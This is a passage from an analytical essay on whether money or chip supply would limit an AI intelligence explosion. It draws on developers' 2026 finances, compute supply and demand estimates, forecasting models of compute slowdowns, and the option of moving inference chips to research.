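In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on AI tests had been falling five- to tenfold a year. They attributed a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Over the same period, the price of running the newest models on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and wrote out more reasoning.

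The price of having AI do a given piece of research should fall quickly. If it falls fivefold a year, a task that now costs 50 times as much as a chat prompt will cost as much as that prompt does today in about two and a half years. The price of the hardest work AI can do may still rise.

Anthropic's Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less per token than Fable 5.1, and it scored 49.1% on a coding test where the older model scored 32.4%. If both used the same number of tokens, each success would cost about half as much with Fable 5.2.

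Companies don't necessarily spend less as a result. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Epoch AI's Emberson valued OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at the prices customers pay. If their average bill started at the $260 in the example and doubled every month, it would exceed a researcher's pay in a little over two months. If a thousand researchers each used $23,000 of computing every working day, the total would be nearly $6 billion a year at list prices, more than a tenth of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026.

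### When running costs would make capital bind

If the first AI system that can do almost all research tasks uses ten times as many tokens as the agent in the example, it would cost the developer roughly $475,000 a year to run, at half the list price. Running 100,000 of these AI researchers would cost about $47 billion a year, close to OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. A developer with $5 billion could run about 10,500 for a year.

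Capital would be the constraint in this case if the developer could rent more chips, because each extra billion dollars would pay for another 2,100 AI researchers. If chips were sold out, the developer would have to wait for new ones or for better software.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the efficiency of running models improves about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of each AI researcher would fall tenfold in two and a half years. The paper's wide range for efficiency growth implies that this fall could take anywhere from 14 months to five and a half years. During an 18-month data centre build, the cost would fall fourfold at the central estimate.

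These figures assume that software progress continues at its recent pace. But the 10,500 AI researchers the developer could afford would greatly outnumber the few hundred people who worked on research at a leading AI company in 2024. Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate is that a much larger increase in labour would make software progress eight times as fast. If these researchers achieved the same speed-up, the tenfold fall in cost would take less than four months. The developer could then run all 100,000 on the original $5 billion a year. If the first AI researchers were so expensive that a developer could afford only a few dozen, they would barely speed up progress, and running costs could keep capital a constraint for years.

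## Money, chips and electricity in 2026

Running costs make capital a constraint only if a developer with more money could get more chips. In late 2026, AI was speeding up research but had not taken it over. The leading developers' accounts give some idea of whether they were short of money or chips at that stage.

### The accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026 and had to publish its finances beforehand. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, but it made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The company mainly blamed compute rented under short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than under its multi-year deals.

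The filing also lists $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without these charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit. The cost of short-term compute is easier to see in the adjusted operating margin, which excludes the donation charges and stock-based pay. That margin fell from 19% of revenue to 15%.

OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from journalists who saw or heard what it told investors. Dina (2026) collected these figures in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

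| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | Almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | Profit of about $2.5 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion |

The revenue gap may be smaller than it looks, because Anthropic includes sales made through cloud companies while OpenAI counts only its share of some of those sales. The difference in profitability is too large to be explained by this accounting difference, since OpenAI spent more than two dollars for every dollar of revenue.

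Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. About $70 billion of it is due within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

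Anthropic must pay for much of the compute it has committed to buy whether or not it uses it, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the company's statement in the filing that its revenue must grow rapidly to meet these commitments.

For now, though, Anthropic has plenty of money. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and then raised a record $81.3 billion in its share sale. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it.

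### How developers pay for the next order

Revenue pays for compute, which helps developers make better models, and better models bring in more revenue. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, calls this a flywheel in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned a little over two dollars for each dollar it spent on compute, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

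Even at that ratio, one year's revenue can't pay for the next year's compute. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). Suppose a developer spends $40 billion on compute this year, earns $80 billion, and wants to spend $160 billion on compute next year. This year's revenue would cover only half of that, even if the developer had no other costs. Sales may grow fast enough to cover the rest, but the developer has to sign the contracts before it knows whether they will. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), buying too much capacity reduces profits, while buying too little drives customers to a rival.

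Investors and lenders fill the gap because they expect the sales to come. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with those plans, and lenders had agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026. The debt includes the $34.5 billion for Google's chips and about $15.2 billion for five data centres with a total capacity of 1.43 gigawatts. A company called Fluidstack will lease these sites for Anthropic's use, and Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

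Most of the guaranteed debt for the chips pays 5.75% interest. Lenders also supplied $4.5 billion without a guarantee, at 8.5%, so they were evidently willing to rely on Anthropic's future revenue in return for a higher rate.

The loop can also run backwards if sales grow more slowly than expected. Investors will then provide less money for the next order, and the developer will have less compute to improve its models and win new customers. Anthropic warns in its filing that its growth rate will probably decline.

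### Spending and debt at the cloud companies

Most of the money for chips and buildings comes from companies much larger than the AI developers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put AI capital spending at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion the quarter before, and projected more than $1 trillion for 2027.

The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, used to pay for their data centres mostly from profits but now borrow heavily as well. The Bank of England expects their AI-related bond sales to more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds sold by companies with good credit ratings, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports that the Bank put the total hyperscalers may have to pay, including bonds,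 leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, at slightly more than $4 trillion.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that this borrowing makes the global financial system more vulnerable, and describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Anthropic is an example of this circularity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent it compute, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it. If Anthropic got into trouble, Google could lose a large customer and the value of its investment, and would have to honour the guarantees it has made. Google might then cut its orders for chips, including chips meant for other developers.

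### What would happen if funding fell

A fall in funding would first stop new orders. Owners would keep using the chips they had already paid for, since running them costs little compared with buying them. Some new chips would also keep arriving. Lenders had already committed $34.5 billion for Anthropic's chips and expected to pay out about $24 billion of it by summer 2027. If they kept to that agreement, a collapse in funding at the end of 2026 would take a year or more to have its full effect on the supply of compute.

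If a developer that rents chips cannot pay, the chips would probably keep running for someone else, so the developer would have less compute but the world's total would not change. If Anthropic defaulted on the lease that Broadcom guarantees, Broadcom would owe the lenders up to $29 billion for losses that remained after a sale of the chips. At one of the five data centres, Google could pay the missed rent and take over the lease.

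Anthropic could put this off for a long time. Its operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, and the money it had at the end of September would have paid for about two years at that rate, even with no revenue. However, part of that money was a credit line, and costs are rising. OpenAI has less room to delay. At its third-quarter rate, it needs about $44 billion a year from investors, lenders or savings to carry on as it is.

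If an intelligence explosion lasted less than a year, a company with Anthropic's reserves could probably pay for the chips it already rents throughout without raising more money. A company that depended on its next funding round might lose its chips before the explosion ended.

### Epoch AI's estimate of supply and demand

Money is of limited use without enough chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens the world's chips could generate and compared this with demand. It assumed that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips were running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model with a trillion parameters. At the end of 2025 there were about 3.4 million of these chips, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.

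A model handles a request in two stages. It processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of calculation. Then it generates its answer one token at a time, and for every token the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory again. Serving many users together is more efficient because each fetch can be used for all of them.

Epoch AI worked this out for a rack of 72 GB200 chips whose users each send a prompt of 8,000 tokens and get an answer of 1,000. If B is the number of users, the time t in milliseconds is roughly:

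t = max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B)

The first term is the time for calculation and the second is the time for moving data. The chips can do both at once, so the slower one determines the total time. With 100 users, the rack takes 919 milliseconds and generates about 109,000 tokens a second. With 869 users, it takes 1.3 seconds and generates about 670,000 tokens a second. Adding more users doesn't increase the rate, because calculation has become the limit. Real racks are slower. After comparing its model with 111 test runs, Epoch AI settled on about 400,000 tokens a second.

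Demand is harder to measure. One of Epoch AI's estimates starts from reported use at Meta and Apple. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at those companies, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

Supply has been growing 3.4-fold a year. The number of tokens that Google processes has been growing about tenfold, and so has an outside estimate for all providers together. Demand is therefore catching up with supply by a factor of about 2.9 a year. If both trends continue, Epoch AI's figures imply that a shortage would arrive at these times, counting from early 2026:

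| Length of prompt | Tokens the chips can write per second | Shortage if demand starts at 4 billion | Shortage if demand starts at 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | After 18 months | After 4 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | After 5 months | After 3 years |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | Already | After 10 months |

Epoch AI concluded that a shortage was probably near, if it hadn't already begun. Agents would run short first because their prompts are long. Epoch expected large models to become more expensive and ordinary users to move to smaller ones.

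The estimate is very rough. It understates supply by leaving out the other 60% of the world's AI computing power, but overstates it by counting every included chip as serving customers, when developers need many of them for research. The growth in demand is the weakest part, because nobody knows how many of the tokens come from small, cheap models.

Prices since then have only partly followed Epoch AI's prediction. Short-term compute was still expensive in the third quarter, yet OpenAI cut its prices aggressively, and price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue compared with the quarter before. More efficient models and strong competition can explain why tokens became cheaper while chips stayed scarce. The technology analyst Benedict Evans doubts that the shortage will last. In *Ways to think about token pricing* he attributes it to sudden demand from a single use,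 software development, and expects a trillion dollars or more of new data centres to relieve it.

### Packaging, memory and grid connections

Those data centres need parts and power that are in short supply. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 lists delays in connecting data centres to the grid, and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Packaging joins a processor and its memory into one unit, so a shortage of it can limit the supply of finished AI chips even when processors are plentiful. Memory is especially important for agents because its speed often determines how fast a model can generate text.

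The agency projects in *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026), a chapter of the *Outlook*, that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly twice as much as in 2025. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, companies have planned far more data centres than the grids can now support and will not build all of them.

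The wait for a grid connection is a bigger obstacle for developers than the price of electricity. In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data centre, doubling that price would make compute only about 7% more expensive.

### Which limit is tighter

An article in The Information introduces a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda with the claim that capital is the main bottleneck. These companies buy chips and rent them out, so they have to raise a great deal of money before they earn any. For companies like these, capital may well be the tighter limit. The article also cites a McKinsey projection that demand for data centres could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, which could require nearly $7 trillion.

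Anthropic's accounts suggest that the supply of chips limited it more than money did. The company had well over $100 billion available but was paying extra for short-term compute, which makes little sense unless it couldn't get cheaper chips soon enough.

The prices of loans and chips support this. Lenders charged Anthropic 2.75 percentage points more for loans without guarantees, partly because those loans are repaid last. That difference would come to about $0.95 billion a year on the whole $34.5 billion, which pays for somewhat more than a gigawatt of chips. The rent for AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, although Todd notes that it had usually fallen by about 30% a year. A 30% rise adds about $2.6 billion a year to the cost of a gigawatt data centre that costs $8.5 billion a year. By this crude measure, the shortage of chips cost a renter more than twice as much as lenders' doubts.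 But interest rates don't reflect loans that lenders refused to make, so the comparison probably understates how hard it is for weaker borrowers to raise money.

A developer with enough money can still outbid others for scarce chips, but the cloud companies that supply Anthropic may keep chips for their own models. Forlini reports that Anthropic lists this as a risk and is leasing dedicated infrastructure partly to depend less on those companies.

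For the coming year, physical supply looks like a tighter limit than money for Anthropic. This is less clear for OpenAI, which needs chips just as badly but loses more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue. Over several years, money is likely to become the tighter limit for both. Anthropic's spending on compute almost certainly can't keep growing fourfold a year. From its present $40 billion, it would reach $640 billion a year in late 2028, more than half of the AI capital spending that Epoch AI expects from the whole industry in 2027.

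### What slower compute growth would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to work out how much a slowdown would delay AI progress. They measured progress by METR's time horizon, which had been doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Their model starts with two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A<sup>1 − β</sup>E<sup>λ</sup>

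Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so AC is effective compute. The function F turns effective compute into a time horizon. E is experiment compute, and the parameter λ (lambda) measures how much faster algorithms improve when researchers have more of it. The parameter β (beta) measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

Research labour doesn't appear in the second equation, so a developer with a million AI researchers would find better algorithms no faster than one with a hundred people and the same compute for experiments. The model therefore rules out a software-only explosion by assumption, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. They offer their forecast as a guide while compute is the bottleneck, or until an explosion starts.

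Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to E<sup>λ</sup>/A<sup>β</sup>, so it rises with experiment compute and falls with past progress. When experiment compute grows at a steady rate, the two effects soon balance, and algorithmic efficiency then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute.

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments each keep a fixed share of research compute. The growth rate of the time horizon is then:

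g<sub>Y</sub> = γ(1 + λ/β)g

Here g is the growth rate of research compute, and γ (gamma) is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

They estimate γ at about 0.45 and assume λ/β is about 0.95, which makes the multiplier about 0.89. If compute grows fourfold a year, the time horizon doubles about every seven months, in line with the historical trend. If compute only doubles each year, the time horizon takes nearly 14 months to double.

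To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in each family share algorithms, so differences between them should come from compute. Time horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, though the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. The researchers do not regard two families as decisive evidence.

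The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending from 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. The model then predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 if compute had kept growing as before. If AI has to succeed 80% of the time, the slowdown delays month-long tasks by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after growth slows.

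Adding human researchers to the model weakens this conclusion only slightly, because halving the growth rate of compute then reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Letting the gains from compute level off strengthens the conclusion, raising the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

The same equations show what would happen if funding collapsed and experiment compute stopped growing. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. If λ is 1, they would become only about 2.2 times as efficient in the first year after the collapse, and about 3.4 times as efficient after two years, rather than about 12 times. Progress would continue on installed hardware, but it would keep slowing.

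Recent progress has been faster than the model predicts. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Under the model, compute would have to grow about 14-fold a year to produce that rate. Anthropic's spending on compute grew fourfold a year. If each dollar also bought 1.49 times as much computation as the year before, its compute grew only about sixfold a year. METR had introduced harder tasks in the meantime, and better training methods may account for much of the gap. If AI's help with research also contributed, the assumption that labour doesn't matter was already failing in 2026, before the slowdown in compute began.

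## Moving installed chips from customers to research

A developer that can't get new chips for research can still reassign some of the chips that serve its customers. This requires no new data centre, so it could happen much faster than buying chips. The gain for research depends on how many chips serve customers. Companies rarely publish that figure, so outsiders have to infer it from leaks and share-sale documents.

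### How developers divide their compute

The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024. Using press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, Epoch AI estimated that the company spent $1.8 billion on serving customers and about $5 billion on research compute. The research total includes $3 billion for training and $2 billion for other research. Journalists reported only $1 billion for other research, but OpenAI had spread that cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and doubled the figure.

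Epoch AI then estimated the cost of training the models OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. A run in the middle of these ranges, with 70,000 chips for 130 days at $2, would cost about $440 million. That is most of the roughly $480 million that Epoch AI attributes to all of OpenAI's final training runs, which is 9.6% of research compute. The ranges are so wide that the true share could easily be half or twice that.

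Denain and Wu added two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending on research compute when they sold shares in Hong Kong. Neither disclosed the cost of its final runs, so Denain and Wu calculated it from the size of each run:

cost = p × C / (3600 × s × u)

C is the number of operations in the run, s is the chip's top speed in operations per second, u is the fraction of that speed the run achieves, and p is the hourly price of a chip. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations on Nvidia's H800 chips would cost about $2.2 million if u is 0.25 and p is $2. Denain and Wu didn't know u or p, so they drew values at random 50,000 times, mostly between 0.15 and 0.35 for u in the main stage of training and between $1.50 and $3 for p. Across those ranges, the run could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million.

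| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. This estimate is probably too low, because MiniMax's total spending still includes its research on Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its spending figure includes fees to outside providers but not hardware the company owns.

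These are shares of spending. Final runs would make up a larger share of computation, because experiments waste more chip time, since chips often sit idle while researchers fix a failed job or prepare the next one. Suppose final runs achieve 30% of a chip's top speed and experiments achieve 15%. OpenAI's final runs, which account for 9.6% of the spending, would then account for about 18% of the computation.

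By either measure, a company that cancelled all its final training runs would free only a modest amount of compute for experiments. Reassigning the chips that serve customers could free more. Serving customers took about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and, according to Epoch AI, roughly half of its compute in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion, or 40% of the total, on serving.

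The only 2026 estimate of how a leading AI developer divides its compute comes from Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. In August he said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that such a developer uses about 50% for research, 10% for developing the models it releases and 40% for serving customers. Across the industry, inference takes about two thirds of AI compute, according to Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026). The two estimates are compatible because many companies run AI models without training any.

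### What research would gain

Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips for customers and 40% for research. Moving all the customer chips to research would multiply research compute by 2.5, but the company can do this only once. If compute has a weight of 0.45 in software progress, progress would become about 1.5 times as fast (2.5<sup>0.45</sup>).

If the company's compute were tripling every year, ordinary growth would have given research the same increase in ten months. The move therefore brings forward less than a year of growth. It would bring forward even less at the leading developers, whose customers use a smaller share of the chips:

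| Share of chips serving customers | Increase in research compute | Increase in the pace of software progress | Months of ordinary growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% (OpenAI, 2024) | 1.4 times | 1.15 times | 3 |
| 40% (Patel's estimate, 2026) | 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 6 |
| 50% (OpenAI, 2025) | 2 times | 1.4 times | 8 |
| 60% (the example) | 2.5 times | 1.5 times | 10 |

Tripling a year is a reasonable round figure for growth in computing power. At the 2.6-fold rate that Epoch AI measured worldwide in 2026, the ten months would become eleven and a half. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, and at that rate the ten months would become eight.

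The weight given to compute matters more. With the exponent of 0.3 in Davidson and Houlden's model, software progress at the company in the example would be only 1.3 times as fast. If the company could also use the extra chips to run 2.5 times as many AI researchers, progress could become as much as 2.5 times as fast.

Six or ten months of growth is a small gain for a company with years to spend, but it matters much more in an explosion that lasts five months, because most chips ordered at the start would arrive too late. Estimates of whether installed hardware is enough should therefore include the chips that serve customers as well as those already doing research.

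### What it would cost in revenue

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Sacra, and its revenue was 1.72 times that, or about $17 billion. If 40% of the compute served customers, as Patel estimates for leading developers, then about $4 billion of compute brought in all of that revenue. Moving it all to research would have meant giving up more than four dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute moved.

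Patel's own figures lead to much the same conclusion. A developer typically pays $10 million to $15 million a year for a megawatt of compute and earns $30 million to $40 million from each megawatt that serves customers. So if it can rent more chips for less than $30 million a megawatt a year, it should rent them and keep its customers. Moving chips to research makes financial sense only when rents rise to about what customers pay, or when no chips are available to rent. Even then, the developer would first take chips from its least profitable customers.

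The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, described a developer with 20 gigawatts that raises the share used for research and training from 60% to 70%. If each gigawatt could earn $100 billion a year from customers, the change would cost $200 billion in annual revenue. With a weight of 0.45, it would make software progress about 7% faster. Dylan Patel expected revenue of $70 billion to $80 billion a gigawatt by the end of 2027, perhaps more, which would reduce the cost to about $150 billion. That is still a very high cost for a 7% gain, unless faster progress brings benefits that ordinary revenue can't.

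### Why companies might do it anyway

Patel expects leading developers to give customers a smaller and smaller share of their compute, and acknowledges that most people expect the opposite. He argues that as models improve, each megawatt serving customers earns more, so a developer can pay for all its chips by using fewer of them to serve customers. The developer could keep the customer share the same and pay out the surplus as dividends, but he expects executives and boards to spend it on building AGI because they believe AGI will be far more profitable. On this view, developers serve customers mainly to fund more research.

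He believes the shift has begun. Anthropic has been adding more compute almost every month, while its revenue is no longer growing as fast as it did in early 2026, so he infers that a growing share of the new chips is going to research. The inference is weak because revenue growth also slows when a company cuts its prices or loses customers to a competitor, and both happened to Anthropic that summer.

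The record before 2026 doesn't support Patel either. OpenAI's research spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, but its spending on customers grew much faster. Sam Altman said in August 2025 that most of what OpenAI was building was for inference (quoted in Willison 2025). However, this evidence dates from a time when AI could do much less AI research.

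The compute forecast that accompanied *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, predicted a shift like the one Patel describes. In the forecast, the leading developer moves compute from outside customers to experiments and synthetic training data as AI takes over more of the research.

Companies' stated priorities also suggest that they would move chips to research. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, reportedly said that the company ranks AI that can do AI research far above models that sell. This account comes second-hand from a social media post about a podcast by The Information, reproduced in the introduction to Naam's *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026). In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's share-sale filing, the company's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

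A company that cares most about self-improvement may still serve as many customers as it can, because their payments fund next year's research chips. It would have a strong reason to stop serving them only if it expected the explosion to come before it needed the revenue. That would be a dangerous bet if Naam is right. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is now just to sustain itself.

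### Contracts, investors and rivals

Developers don't control all the chips that run their models. Amazon and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through their own cloud services, on chips they operate themselves. Epoch AI estimates that these chips would add roughly 25% to each developer's compute, but a developer can't simply reassign them to its own experiments.

A developer can switch its rented chips from serving customers to research, but it still has to pay for them. Kahn points out that Anthropic's customers are free to leave, and many probably would if Anthropic made its service slower or scarcer to free chips for research. Their money would then help a rival outbid Anthropic for the next data centre.

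Outside shareholders could do little to stop Anthropic moving chips from customers to research. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a company organised by its co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect a majority of the board. But investors can still refuse to buy new shares, and lenders can refuse to make new loans.

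The obstacle is therefore much smaller for a company that doesn't need new money soon. Anthropic could live on its reserves for a long time, but OpenAI already runs at a large loss and would have to replace any lost revenue almost immediately. Whether a developer can afford to turn customers away during an explosion could depend on how much capital it raised beforehand.

If rivals can save on research by copying a leader's best model, the leader has some reason to keep that model from customers, which would also free the chips that served it. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders and skip many of their expensive experiments. MiniMax fits this idea, since it spends a larger share of its research compute on final runs, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai's share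 is close to OpenAI's, so the evidence is thin.

Patel finds it plausible that developers would keep their best models to themselves for six months during an explosion. But he warns that holding models back reduces revenue, because the older models on sale face stronger competition. He thought this was already happening in August 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both withholding models.

### Chips that suit one job better than another

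Chips that serve customers well may be poorly located for training. According to Patel, Anthropic used less than 200 megawatts for about two months in the main stage of training its Mythos model, although it had far more compute. The chips in a large training run must exchange results constantly, which is hard to arrange across several sites. A developer that frees a gigawatt of chips in ten different places therefore can't just add them to its next training run.

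Developers also design models around particular chips. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI's Real 100x*, DeepSeek designed parts of its model to suit an Nvidia chip, so the model runs poorly on Google's chips. This obstacle may be shrinking. In October 2026, SemiAnalysis described Amazon's Trainium, a chip known for inference, as now good for training too.

These limits matter less for a software explosion than they seem to. AI researchers run by inference, so chips that served customers' requests can run them instead. Much of modern training also involves a model attempting problems and learning from the results, and the attempts are inference too. Small experiments fit within one site. Near-frontier experiments are harder to accommodate because they need many connected chips, and some sceptics think progress depends on them.

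### The rest of the world's chips

A developer that wants still more compute without waiting for construction has to get it from someone else. There is plenty to get. Epoch AI's estimates for the five developers with the most compute at the end of 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents, are:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 1.3–2.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | 1.0–2.5 |
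| Anthropic | 1.2 | 0.8–1.7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 | 0.6–1.6 |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.6 | 0.6–0.7 |

Together the five developers used about 6.1 million chips. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but not all were running. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were in operation and the five developers used 38% of them. If installation takes six months, about 12 million were in operation and they used about half. Epoch AI concludes that they probably used less than half. Smaller AI companies use some of the remaining chips, and others run systems that choose advertisements or generate video.

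If OpenAI had rented all of the roughly 10 million chips that the five developers weren't using and given them to research, its research compute would have grown about twelvefold. With a weight of 0.45, software progress would have become about three times as fast. This is far more than OpenAI could gain by turning away its customers. If these chips used as much power per unit of computing as OpenAI's do, they would need about 11 gigawatts. At $10 million to $15 million a megawatt, renting them would cost roughly $110 billion to $160 billion a year.

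The actual price would be much higher, because the present users would have to give up the chips. Patel points out that almost anyone can rent chips at $10 million to $15 million a megawatt, run a free model such as Kimi on them and make a profit, so an owner has no reason to hand over chips at that price. SpaceX was able to charge Anthropic and Google $25 million to $40 million a megawatt because it had finished chips while others were still building. At $40 million, the 11 gigawatts would cost more than $400 billion a year.

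Many of the chips wouldn't be for rent at any price in the short term. Cloud companies usually sign up a customer before they build, since they need the contract to get a loan, so most running chips are already committed to a customer. Patel names Meta and SpaceX as the main exceptions, since both can build with their own money and decide later whether to use the chips or rent them out. Some owners can also take back chips they have rented out. For example, either side can end Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 with 90 days' notice.

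Two of the five developers could get more chips without bidding for them. Google had about 4 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, and could have increased DeepMind's compute 2.5 times by giving it all of them. Meta could have roughly doubled its own laboratory's compute. Giving DeepMind every chip would have required Google to abandon its advertising systems and cloud customers. Google could instead decline to renew some cloud contracts, such as Anthropic's, which would strengthen DeepMind and weaken a rival.

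OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company to give them chips, so they need money to get them. A developer that outbids the current user of a running chip may wait only weeks for it. Capital could therefore be a constraint even in an explosion that lasts a few months, provided that some owners are free to sell. The claim that new funding stops mattering during an explosion relies on the long wait for new data centres, so this is an important exception to it.

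Such bidding could draw chips into AI research from other uses, such as advertising, as well as move them between rival laboratories. Those other uses probably account for more than half of the world's AI compute, so higher bids could speed up research as a whole. The potential gain shrinks as the leading developers' share of compute grows. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

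Patel expects it to happen sooner. He estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic are taking about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and will take 40% to 50% of what is added in 2027. New chips do several times as much work per watt as old ones, so he thinks the two companies could control most of the world's usable AI compute by the end of 2028. He says this would require them to pay $25 million to $50 million a megawatt, and Google, Meta and Amazon to be willing to sell.

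After that, few chips would be left to take from anyone else. Epoch AI calculates that to keep quadrupling their compute, the leading developers would need global spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

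## Anthropic's acceleration and the part played by research compute

For most of 2026, outsiders could judge how much AI was speeding up AI research only from surveys, small trials and companies' own statements. Then METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic was adding chips the whole time, so the cause of the acceleration is disputed. If it happened mostly because AI made researchers more productive, an intelligence explosion on already installed hardware looks more likely. If Anthropic also needed many more chips for experiments, part of the acceleration depended on spending more on hardware.

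### What METR measured

METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

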